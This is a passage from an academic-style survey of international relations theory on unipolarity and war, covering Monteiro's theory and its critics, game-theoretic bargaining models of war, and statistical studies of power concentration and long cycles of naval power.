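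A recalcitrant minor power then arms itself. It improves its conventional defences, looks for ways to offset the unipole's strengths and, if it can, seeks nuclear weapons, which would make it a major power. The unipole objects because it could then no longer coerce or overthrow that government, the government's neighbours might arm in response, and other states might join the new major power in balancing. It therefore demands that the state stop. If the state gives in, it certainly remains exposed. If it refuses, it will probably lose a war, but it has some chance of getting the weapons. Monteiro expects such states to refuse and the unipole to launch a preventive war while it still can. The underlying cause is a commitment problem, since the weak state cannot reliably promise never to build the weapons and the unipole cannot reliably promise never to attack.

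War can also begin when a weak state tests how much change the unipole will tolerate. It might seize territory, for example, expecting no response. If the unipole instead demands that it withdraw, the state may refuse for fear of looking weak. Monteiro interprets Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait this way, and notes that American leaders were unsure at first whether to reverse it.

Such a war affects other states too. Other recalcitrant governments learn what may happen to a state without nuclear weapons, and they may speed up their own nuclear programmes while the unipole is busy. States elsewhere may also fight each other because the unipole has less attention for them. Monteiro's example is the Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which broke out in May 1999 while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia. This is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, Pakistan had begun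 planning the operation years earlier.

### Offensive dominance

Under offensive dominance, the unipole itself demands change. Monteiro expects it to conquer territory only rarely, because nationalism makes conquest difficult. It is more likely to try to replace or disarm a hostile government. Few governments will accept demands that threaten their survival, so the unipole may use force. These demands also frighten other weak states into arming, and the unipole has the same reasons as before to stop them.

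Monteiro's main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American officials that their country had nuclear weapons. Iran also expanded its nuclear programme after 2002. Both programmes were decades old by then, so the invasion can at most explain why the two governments sped them up.

Defensive and offensive dominance are hard to tell apart in practice. Monteiro's article treats the Kosovo war as a result of defensive dominance, in which Serbia misjudged how much ethnic violence the United States would tolerate. But Jeffrey Taliaferro, another reviewer in the roundtable, describes it as one of the book's examples of offensive dominance. Both labels are reasonable, because NATO was punishing violence but was also forcing a government to give up control of a province. Monteiro expects the unipole to fight minor powers under either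 strategy, so the label matters mainly for his predictions about Russia and China. He argues in the book that offensive dominance near a major power will cause that power to arm.

### Disengagement

If the unipole leaves a region, it has less reason to fight there, but the region's states must deal with one another alone. Monteiro treats each such region as a small international system. Several strong states in a region face the same dangers of miscalculation and buck-passing as great powers in a multipolar system. If there are two, the weaker cannot find a strong local ally. If one state dominates, it threatens its weaker neighbours, as the unipole does globally. Major powers could even fight each other in these regions, which Monteiro thinks unlikely while the unipole practises defensive dominance.

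To stay out of war, the unipole would have to leave every region except its own, end its alliances and bring its forces home. If it left Asia but stayed in the Middle East, weak Asian states would see how it treated weak states there and would arm in case it came back. Taliaferro could not imagine an American president doing all this unless the economy collapsed. Monteiro agreed but said he had included this option because his theory covers any possible unipole.

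The United States has not withdrawn from the world since 1989, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if it did. Monteiro argues that a dominant unipole poses a danger to weak states that would be smaller or absent if there were another great power. He makes a weaker claim about disengagement, which is that there is no reason to expect regions the unipole has left to be more peaceful than they would be in a world with several great powers.

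### How a unipole chooses its strategy

Although Monteiro does not claim that the distribution of power determines which strategy the unipole will choose or which states will fight, he expects a new unipole to begin with dominance, for two reasons. It has usually made alliances during an earlier great-power rivalry and tends to keep them. It may also be tempted to remake the world while no one can stop it. Later, its wars may exhaust it or turn its citizens against the policy, and it may withdraw. It can also follow different strategies in different places. The United States largely disengaged from Africa after it left Somalia in 1994, but kept its commitments in Europe and East Asia.

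In the book, Monteiro adds an economic choice. The unipole can accommodate the growth of other major powers or try to contain it, for instance by restricting trade, investment or supplies of raw materials. He reasons that a state with nuclear weapons is safe from conquest, so it will try to match the unipole's conventional forces only if the unipole threatens its future prosperity or its security in its own region. The unipole therefore has to consider both the wars it will fight against minor powers and the military competition it will provoke among major powers.

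| Unipole's strategy | Wars with minor powers | Do rising major powers build up against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance, accommodating growth | Frequent | No |
| Defensive dominance, containing growth | Frequent | Yes |
| Offensive dominance | Frequent | Yes, if they are in the region concerned |
| Disengagement | None, if complete | They arm against one another and eventually catch up |

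Monteiro recommends the combination in the first row, which he calls "defensive accommodation", to the United States. He thinks that American dominance benefits the country greatly and that wars against minor powers do it relatively little harm. In the article, he had observed that disengagement would be the best strategy for a unipole that simply wanted to stay out of wars. Defensive accommodation is a way to make American dominance last, and Monteiro accepts that this will mean frequent wars. His calculation considers only losses to the United States and leaves out the people of the countries where it fights, who suffer most of the deaths.

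He also considers two changes in military technology that would end the conditions his theory describes. If nearly every state had nuclear weapons, the unipole could no longer threaten weaker states. If the unipole could destroy every other state's nuclear weapons in a first strike, it might become a hegemon.

### Nuclear weapons and rising powers

The recommendation depends on the claim that nuclear weapons make major powers feel secure. Layne thought this claim contradicted the rest of the theory. He argued that if fear of nuclear war keeps a rising power from challenging a friendly unipole, it should also keep that power from challenging a hostile one, because the war would be just as destructive. Monteiro resolved the apparent contradiction by replying that a state will take greater risks when its survival is in danger.

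Layne's historical objection is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing intensely in conventional arms even after each could destroy the other. Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did at Kargil. Monteiro could answer that the superpowers were trying to contain each other, so his conditions for restraint did not hold. He left readers to judge whether the two border conflicts counted against his argument.

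Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, doubted that accommodation would satisfy China, because its leaders wanted control of Taiwan and other disputed territory and wanted the United States to give up its alliances along the Chinese coast. He noted that China had increased its defence budget by 170 per cent in a decade. Monteiro answered that these were regional aims and that China had not tried to match American forces around the world. The United States has since abandoned part of the policy Monteiro recommended, restricting exports of advanced computer chips to China in October 2022. Later events therefore cannot easily settle the matter, since both Monteiro's argument and his critics' would now predict that China will build forces that can fight far from home.

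### Other motives for war

Layne agreed with Monteiro that unipolarity is not peaceful but gave different reasons. He argued that a state with overwhelming force and no rival is easily tempted to use that force. It may also fight in places of little importance to show allies that it will keep its promises and to warn possible challengers. In 2005 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had shown other countries what the United States could do to those that wanted to "make mischief".

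Monteiro objected that if a unipole's nature makes it fight, it should fight all the time, and that Layne could not explain why it fights more in some years than in others. He added that war is expensive and that even a powerful state would rather get its way without fighting. He was more convinced by the political scientist Todd Sechser's argument that a weak state resists because it fears that one concession will lead to further demands. In this account, the weak state's concern for its own reputation leads to war.

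Taliaferro objected that Monteiro cannot fully explain changes in the unipole's behaviour either, because he leaves out domestic politics and leaders' beliefs. Taliaferro asked why the George W. Bush administration turned to offensive dominance in the Middle East, and why it attacked Iraq. Iraq had been growing weaker for years, and United Nations inspections had reduced the threat from its weapons programmes. Iran was growing stronger and had a nuclear programme that American intelligence knew about. Monteiro replied that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States became less willing to live with uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. He accepted that his theory omits domestic politics and encouraged others to add it. His reply explains why the United States became more willing to use force, but not why it chose Iraq over Iran.

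Taliaferro also asked why so few minor powers resist the unipole if all of them lack a nuclear deterrent. One reason may be that the unipole itself sponsors states such as Japan. Monteiro answered that local rivals of the unipole's friends and governments with a hostile ideology are more likely to resist, but he admitted that he could not fully explain which states will. That makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can easily call a state recalcitrant once the United States has fought it.

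Terrorist groups are another gap in Monteiro's theory. He conceded that it covers them only when they capture a state or territory. Wohlforth had already found it hard to connect the theory with what the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the White House did before the invasion of Afghanistan. The longest war the United States has fought as the only great power therefore began for reasons largely outside the theory.

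### Whether a second great power would protect weak states

Beckley questioned whether unipolarity did much to cause these wars. A weak state with a powerful enemy wants nuclear weapons in any system, he argued, and the enemy always has trouble making a credible promise not to attack. Both superpowers repeatedly clashed with minor powers during the Cold War. They also had more reason to, because a small country that changed sides seemed to strengthen the rival. A unipole has no equal rival, so it has less reason to care about small, distant countries.

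Monteiro answered that the commitment problem exists everywhere but is worse under unipolarity. A weak state without a sponsor gains more from nuclear weapons, so its promise not to build them is harder to believe. Attacking it is also less dangerous for the unipole, because no other great power will join the war.

Both arguments could be right, though they describe opposing effects. Suppose that a superpower in the Cold War values the removal of a hostile government at 10 units and expects to lose 6 in the war. It also sees a 5 per cent chance that the other superpower will intervene, which would add a loss of 200. Its expected loss is 6 plus 10, or 16, so it does not attack. Without the other superpower, the expected loss falls to 6. The unipole then attacks if removing the government is still worth 10, but not if it is worth only 5 because that government can no longer help a rival. Monteiro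 emphasises the lower expected loss and Beckley the lower stakes, but neither measured which had fallen further.

Beckley's strongest evidence, written in 2015, was that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Syria may be an exception. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian building that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor, and American officials said that construction had begun in 2001. Monteiro did not dispute Beckley's claim, but replied that the most likely candidates (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had programmes when the Cold War ended. Unipolarity therefore cannot have caused those programmes to begin, though it may have given the four governments more reason to continue.

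By Monteiro's own count, preventive action against nuclear weapons explained one major American war in 25 years, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When he made that count, Iran had just agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which fits his argument. But he needs other causes to explain most of the wars since 1990, such as the weaker state's miscalculation, which he saw in Kuwait and Kosovo.

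In 2012, Wohlforth questioned a more basic premise of the argument, that having a sponsor makes weak states safer. States find it hard to obtain reliable guarantees in any system, as Monteiro had acknowledged in a footnote. Beckley later added that only some minor powers had such guarantees during the Cold War, and that most of those states still developed nuclear weapons or considered doing so because they feared their protector would abandon them.

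Wohlforth also argued that when a sponsor does keep its promise, it can widen or prolong the war. In 1950 Chinese troops saved North Korea from defeat, and the fighting continued until 1953. Monteiro's reply to the 2015 reviewers did not address this problem directly, and his point about escalation makes it more serious. A sponsor protects a weak state by making an attack on it more dangerous for everyone, so if the attacker is not deterred, the war may be much larger.

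Wohlforth suggested testing whether sponsors help by comparing cases that were as similar as possible except for the number of great powers in the system. Monteiro wrote in the 2015 exchange that because wars are so rare, claims about which kind of system is more prone to conflict are not worth making. But he makes such claims himself when he compares the rate of great-power wars in three periods in his article, and when he argues that weak states are in more danger without a sponsor. At least one Cold War case counts against that argument. The United States fought North Vietnam for eight years even though North Vietnam had the support of both the Soviet Union and China.

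## Bargaining models of power and war

Monteiro and Beckley both explained a unipole's wars by weighing what it stood to gain from fighting against what it would lose. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this comparison cannot explain a war by itself. War kills people and uses up money, so two governments that could foresee the result would both be better off agreeing to it without fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they fail to make such a deal. Political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when governments fail to agree and whether the balance of power affects this.

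### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon imagined two people bargaining over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In the general version, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A prefers peace if its share is above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. The deals between these limits form the bargaining range. If each side's cost is 0.1 and A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance is 80 per cent, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9. Making A stronger moves the range but does not close it, so an imbalance of power is not enough to cause a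 war.

Waltz argued that wars occur because no government above the states prevents them. On the bargaining view, anarchy explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when a settlement would do them less harm.

The model assumes that states do not seek risk and that they can divide whatever is at stake. Some stakes look indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia quarrelled in 1870. Fearon thought that governments could usually get round this by adding money or concessions on other matters. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are commitment problems, because two states could draw lots for a throne but nothing would make the loser honour the result. That leaves private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons why bargaining fails.

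### Private information

A government knows more than its rivals do about its own army, plans and willingness to fight. It could tell them, but it has reasons to lie. It may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it so that an enemy cannot prepare. Its rivals know this and discount what it says. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

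Fearon's clearest example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not prove this without revealing how it meant to fight. Russia kept refusing the compromises Japan offered. Governments can make their warnings more believable by taking costly steps such as mobilising troops, but these can themselves cause the war.

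### Power and benefits

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) used a model with private information to compare equal and unequal power. He observed that as the imbalance grows, the weaker state becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but the stronger state demands more. Organski and others who think preponderance is peaceful emphasise the weaker state's willingness to concede, while balance-of-power theorists emphasise the stronger state's growing demands.

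In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing a division of the stakes, and either can attack instead of accepting an offer. The outcome depends on how much each already has. Suppose a state expects to win 70 per cent of the stakes in a war but lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of them by fighting, so that war is worth 60 per cent to it. The state is satisfied if it already holds 70 per cent, but prefers war to the status quo if it holds only 50 per cent.

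A rival that knew these figures would avoid war by offering the dissatisfied state 60 per cent. But suppose the rival cannot tell whether that state would lose 10 per cent or only 2 per cent by fighting. Offering 68 per cent would keep the peace in either case and leave the rival with 32. Offering 60 would leave it with 40 if accepted, but would lead to war if the other state would lose only 2. If the rival also expects to lose 10 per cent by fighting, war would leave it with 20, which is worse than either settlement. It still does better on average by risking war with the smaller offer, as long as it thinks the chance of the 2 per cent loss is less than 40 per cent.

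In the case Powell worked out in full, each state thinks the other's losses from fighting could be anything from nothing to the entire value of the stakes, with every amount equally likely. If d is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its present share of the stakes, the chance of war is d − d² until d reaches one half, and stays at 25 per cent for larger gaps.

| A's chance of winning | A's present share | Gap | Chance of war |
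|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 24% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 24% |

War is least likely when the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power, so neither parity nor preponderance is peaceful in itself. Two equally strong states are safe if they hold equal shares of the benefits, but not if one holds 90 per cent. A dominant state poses little danger to others if it already has what its strength could win, but becomes dangerous if it has much less. The exact percentages depend on what the states believe about each other's costs of fighting, but the general result holds under much broader assumptions.

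Powell's argument is close to Gilpin's view that great wars occur when the distribution of power no longer matches the order built on it. It also qualifies Wohlforth's argument, since a clear lead brings peace only if the leader is roughly content with what it has. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became much more likely to get its way by force against states such as Iraq and Serbia, whose governments and policies had not changed to reflect this shift in power. By Powell's reasoning, the early years of unipolarity should have been dangerous for such states, and the danger should have shrunk as they gave way or were defeated.

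This is hard to check because, as Powell acknowledged, nobody has a good measure of how much a state values the existing order. He thought this might be one reason statistical studies disagreed. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, found that great-power wars between 1648 and 1815 were more likely when the rival sides were about equally strong, while others found that equality was safer. Such studies had generally compared states' strength without accounting for what each state already held.

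### Preventive war

A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has private information. One kind arises when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage, since neither side can then trust the other to wait. Fearon thought first-strike advantages seldom caused wars by themselves and that preventive war was more common. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

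Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 1 in every period. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 per cent chance from the next period on. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the winner keeps the territory permanently. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, in every period. If it waits, fighting will be worth 0.1 − 0.1, or 0, and its rival will have no reason to offer it anything. To prevent a war, the rising state can offer at most the whole yield of the current period.

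The declining state therefore chooses between fighting, which gives it 0.4 in every period, and peace, which gives it 1 now and nothing afterwards. Its choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) and peace is worth 1, so the state fights if δ is greater than 0.6. If δ is 0.9, for example, fighting is worth 4.

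Both states would be better off if they split the territory equally for ever, since each would get 0.5 per period instead of 0.4. The rising state would gladly promise this today. But once it is strong it can take nearly everything, and the declining state knows it. The declining state may not expect an attack at all; it fights because of the peace it would later have to accept. Fearon interpreted the 1991 Gulf War in this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have allowed it to drive a much harder bargain. (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is one of several works that apply such reasoning to AI, in its case to the period before one state develops superintelligence.)

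A smaller shift in power gives the declining state less reason to fight. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, it would need a discount factor above about 0.86 to choose war. A rising state can sometimes prevent war by giving up some of what makes it stronger, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains.

Debs (2024) pointed out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that the starting balance matters too. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning again falls by 40 points, but from 90 per cent to 50. It now fights at any discount factor above one third, because war already gives it 0.8 per period and the rising state can concede at most 0.2 more in the current period. A very strong state therefore has more reason than a moderately strong one to stop a weak state from catching up. This supports Monteiro's claim that a unipole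 will attack minor powers that arm, provided the weapons would cause a large, rapid shift in the balance.

### Arming in secret

In the example, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build weapons. In their model, if everyone could see that decision, the threat of a preventive attack would deter the state from arming, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when a state can hide what it is doing. It may then hope to finish a weapon before its enemies find out, and they may attack on suspicion.

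An attack on suspicion can be rational and still be a mistake. Suppose that a strong state would lose 10 units by fighting a preventive war, and 40 if another state's secret weapons programme succeeded. Attacking is rational if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above 25 per cent. If it correctly put the chance at 30 per cent for each of ten states and attacked them all, about seven would have had no programme. If it would lose only 4 units by fighting, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent would be enough.

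One danger of unipolarity is that the strongest state needs less evidence before it attacks, because it can win with few losses and no other great power will add to them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the grounds that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, but found none. United Nations inspectors had been working there until days before the invasion, so even inspections may not prevent a war if the stronger state doubts that they can detect hidden weapons.

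Uncertainty can also make states more cautious. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states foresee shifts in power and instead has them estimate those shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models with perfect foresight, because a government that is unsure whether its rival will keep growing has less reason to fight now.

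### Very unequal opponents

A state that threatens another must also convince it that giving in will bring safety. Between equally strong states, the threat is harder to believe than the promise of safety. A much stronger state can make believable threats, but the weaker state may doubt its promises. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels backed by NATO overthrew and killed him. This gave North Korea reason to doubt that giving up its own nuclear programme would keep it safe.

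Sechser similarly argues that weak states resist because they expect one concession to lead to further demands. Debs found two weaknesses in this argument. First, Sechser's model assumes that the weak state considers another crisis more likely than the strong state does, and it is not clear why that should be so. A strong state with commitments all over the world might have more reason than the weak state to worry about its reputation. Second, distrust does not have to end in war, because a weak state that expects more demands later can ask for a better deal now.

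Debs offered another explanation, using a model in which two sides can bargain and fight twice, and each is unsure how capable and determined the other is. The strong state makes a harsh offer because it hopes its enemy will collapse in the first battle, so that it will never have to make concessions again. The weak state refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then find the strong state tired of the war. Both can be optimistic without being irrational because they are hoping for different things. Debs applied the model to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945. His opening example was Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022, when Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities.

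If Debs is right, an imbalance of power can be dangerous even when power is not about to shift, which supports Monteiro's argument. But the danger comes from the imbalance between two opponents, and every system has unequal pairs of states. One of Debs's other examples, the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939, took place in a multipolar system. To show that unipolarity is more dangerous, one would have to show that it produces more confrontations between unequal opponents or makes each one more likely to end in war.

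### Three or more states

A model with two states cannot represent polarity, because the difference between one great power and several lies partly in who else might join a war. Powell called this the most significant limitation of his own model. If three states had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all military strength, and the chance of winning were proportional to strength, the weakest would have a 29 per cent chance against the strongest alone, and a 50 per cent chance with the third state's help. If the shares were 80, 10 and 10, an ally would raise a weaker state's chance only from 11 to 20 per cent.

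*Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models bargaining among three states that know everything about one another and whose strength does not change. These states always avoid war, but the possibility of war still determines their alliances, including whether states balance against a stronger one or join it. In this model, a weak state without a sponsor would have to accept worse terms but would not have to fight, so the lack of an effective ally does not by itself make an attack more likely. Monteiro's argument about sponsors therefore needs the commitment problem he added to it, or some other obstacle to a deal.

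In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model any number of countries bargaining while their military strength changes over time, partly at random. This is much closer to the world that polarity theorists describe, since a shift in power between two states may alter what all the others can demand.

*Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that in some older models with many states, R. Harrison Wagner, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook called a system stable if every state could guarantee its own survival. States in such a system can still fight over territory, so these models are not evidence about how peaceful a system with a given number of great powers would be.

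The bargaining approach lets both sides of the polarity debate state their claims more clearly. Waltz's fear of miscalculation among several great powers becomes a claim about private information. A government often knows better than its enemies what its allies will fight for, and with more great powers, there is more such information to guess at. Monteiro's fear for weak states can be restated as a claim about how far a new weapon would shift the balance between them and the unipole. Both mechanisms are coherent, and they could operate in the same system, in disputes with different opponents.

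### What the models can establish

Bargaining models can expose gaps in arguments about unipolarity and war. If a unipole fights because nobody can stop it, we still need to know why its victim does not give in first. The argument that nobody fights a unipole because the unipole would win overlooks its ability to keep asking for more. A model can also prove that a proposed cause can produce war between rational states, but it cannot show how often it does.

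The conclusions of bargaining models also depend on the rules of the bargaining. Powell compared his result with those of two other models. In an earlier model by Fearon, where one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept this or fight, the balance of power doesn't affect the chance of war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman assumed that domestic politics determines how much each state demands, and found that war was least likely when power was unequal. Real crises contain elements of each model, and no theorem can determine which model fits a particular crisis.

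*War Is in the Error Term* makes the more basic criticism that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Most governments keep secrets from their rivals, and most of them stay at peace. On this view, whether a particular dispute leads to war is partly a matter of chance, so even someone who knew the balance of power and what information each side had could not predict which crises would end in fighting.

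Fearon also treated each state as a single decision-maker that bears the burdens of its own wars. He left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens, though he considered such cases very important in practice. This omission is a problem for any study of unipolarity because a unipole usually fights far from home against enemies who can do little damage there. Its leaders may therefore have less to lose from war than a model of the whole country would suggest.

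## Statistical studies of power concentration and war

Since the 1960s, political scientists have compared the distribution of power with the amount of war over periods of a century or more, looking for evidence that bargaining models cannot provide. If dominance brings peace, wars should have been rarer or smaller in years when one state was far more powerful than the others.

There are few unipolar years to study. Most researchers therefore measure power concentration, which is how unequally the leading states share military and economic capabilities. Concentration changes a little every year, so it allows many more comparisons than the number of great powers does. But a highly concentrated system is not necessarily unipolar.

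### The concentration index

The usual measure comes from James Lee Ray and J. David Singer, then at the University of Michigan. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, wanted an index that ran from zero to one however many states it covered. Economists already had the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares, but its lowest possible value depends on the number of firms. Three equal powers would score 0.33 and ten equal powers 0.10, although neither system has any inequality. Ray and Singer corrected for this. If N is the number of states and p is each state's share of the total, their index is

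CON = √((Σp² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N))

They estimated the shares from six figures for each country: military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population.

Suppose five powers have 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of all capabilities. The squares of these shares add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.26. Subtracting 1/5 leaves 0.06, dividing by 4/5 gives 0.075, and the square root is about 0.27. The system has about 27 per cent of the greatest possible concentration.

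| Shares of five powers (%) | Sum of squares | CON |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 45, 45, 4, 3, 3 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The two systems have almost the same concentration scores (0.50 and 0.51), but one has a single dominant state and the other has two equal ones. Wohlforth and Waltz would disagree about which is safer, and no study that uses only this index can show who is right.

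The index also depends on which states researchers include. If a sixth state with almost no capabilities joins the system that scores 0.50, the score rises to 0.53, although nothing has changed among the original five. Most studies use the Correlates of War project's list of "major powers". The project applies this term to all the leading states, including the great powers, while Monteiro uses it more narrowly. The project's list for 1816 contains Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia, and it later adds Italy, the United States, Japan and China.

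### Concentration and war since 1816

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first well-known test in 1972, in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War*. They covered 1820 to 1965 and measured war in nation-months, so three countries fighting for ten months each counted as 30. Greater concentration of power was associated with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

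"Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965" proposed that uncertainty links the concentration of power to war. When states are about equally strong, governments can't easily tell who would win a war, which may make them cautious or lead both sides to expect victory. On this reasoning, uncertainty discouraged war in the nineteenth century and encouraged it in the twentieth. But the data do not explain why its effect would have reversed around 1900.

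Wayman used the same project's data for 1815 to 1965, measured about every five years. He classified power as bipolar when the two strongest states had more than half of the major powers' capabilities, and as multipolar otherwise. Power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' interstate wars began in those years. These wars therefore broke out about 28 per cent less often per year than under bipolarity, but Wayman did not consider the difference statistically significant.

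He found a larger difference in the size of wars. Three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under bipolarity were of low magnitude. The difference shrank somewhat but persisted when he moved the dividing lines.

This result is consistent with Waltz's fear that allies can drag great powers into a general war. It may reflect how wars spread more than how they begin, since governments usually avoid wars they expect to be long and bloody, and wars often grow because other states join unexpectedly. But it provides very little evidence about unipolarity. Under Wayman's rule, a system in which one state had 60 per cent of all capabilities and four rivals had 10 per cent each would count as bipolar, because the top two states together would have 70 per cent.

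*The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* examines how polarity relates to the length of wars from 1816 to 1992. It uses five measures of polarity and a statistical model that estimates how likely a war is to end at each point in its course. On average, wars lasted longer when the system had more poles. The article describes this as only initial support for the hypothesis.

In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) found that wars began most often at middling levels of power concentration and less often when concentration was very low or very high. This inverted U fits neither balance-of-power theory, which expects war to become steadily more likely as power concentrates, nor the view that preponderance is peaceful, which expects the opposite. One possible reason for the pattern is that when power is widely spread, many different coalitions can stop an aggressor.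 As power becomes more concentrated, fewer coalitions are strong enough, but the strongest state may not yet be so far ahead that resistance is hopeless.

An inverted U could explain some of the earlier disagreement, because researchers would find that concentration is associated with more war if their data came mostly from the rising side of the curve, and with less war if their data came mostly from the falling side. But in Wayman's figures, concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, when Mansfield's curve predicts relatively few wars. Both findings can still be right, because Mansfield studied how often wars began, and the least concentrated years may have had few wars but the worst ones.

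Mansfield also separated the number of major powers from the inequality among them, which the index combines. A system can become more concentrated when a power drops out or when one of the remaining powers grows, and these changes may affect war differently.

### Alliances and cooperation among major powers

Wayman measured alliances separately from capabilities. He treated states that had all promised to defend one another as one bloc, then divided the number of poles (blocs plus unattached major powers) by the number of major powers. If three of five major powers formed a bloc and the other two stood alone, there would be three poles and a score of 0.6. Over the whole period, this score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the concentration index, so the distribution of power was almost unrelated to how countries aligned.

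In the twentieth century, war tended to decrease when alliances became less polarised. The correlation between changes in the alliance score and changes in the magnitude of war was −0.56, but it comes from only about a dozen five-year periods. In the nineteenth century, looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggested that rising hostility might have caused both, with governments that feared war leaving their blocs to keep their options open.

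Bruce Bueno de Mesquita studied the same century and found the opposite of Wayman's result. He counted the poles among all states, not only the major powers, and then counted the pairs of poles. The number of pairs correlated positively (0.32) with the amount of war in the following five years. The 1950s were one of the four decades in which alliances were most multipolar by his measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

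Wayman thought that counting every bloc equally caused much of the difference. Under Bueno de Mesquita's method, Finland and Mongolia formed a bloc in 1960. Adding it to the ten other blocs raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, the same increase as adding NATO would have caused. Wayman's choice to leave out all but the strongest states seems better for explaining wars among those states, but it is harder to defend for a theory about all wars.

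Cooperation may also affect whether concentrated power brings peace. An analysis of the years 1816 to 2007 combined the concentration of capabilities with a scale of coordination among the major powers. A year gained 1 point if nearly all of them belonged to the same security institutions or congresses, and 1 point if nearly all belonged to an alliance that was not directed against another major power. It lost 1.5 points if some of them formed an alliance against another. The analysis concluded that a more peaceful world requires both concentrated power and cooperation among the major powers.

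The years just after the Congress of Vienna, 1816 to 1822, had the highest possible score. The main Cold War years, 1950 to 1970, had the lowest, and the period after 1995 fell in between because the major powers shared institutions but were also rivals. These scores depend on weights chosen in advance so that a hostile alliance would cancel one form of cooperation but not both. The scale also uses a different test for hostile alliances after 1945, when treaties stopped naming their targets. Even so, the conclusion fits Wohlforth's later view that a lead in power is not enough to keep the peace.

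### Long cycles of naval power

Data on capabilities from 1816 onward cover only one clear change of leadership, from Britain to the United States. George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, looked much further back. In his long-cycle theory, one state after another becomes the world's leading economic and naval power, loses its lead and gives way to a successor after a major war.

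Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, explain how the decline of a leading economy ends in global war. New technologies and trade routes appear in bursts, and the country that develops them first earns large profits for a time. It uses some of this money to build a navy that can protect its trade across the oceans. Other countries then copy its methods, established producers at home resist change, and growth slows. As the lead shrinks, a challenger appears, usually a land power trying to dominate Europe, and the leader and its allies fight a global war against it. No challenger has won, but Britain came out of one such war stronger than its ally the Netherlands and replaced it as leader, and the United States later replaced Britain in the same way.

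| World power | Global war | Leadership | Loss of legitimacy | Loss of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1494–1516 | 1516–1540 | 1540–1560 | 1560–1580 |
| Netherlands | 1580–1609 | 1609–1640 | 1640–1660 | 1660–1688 |
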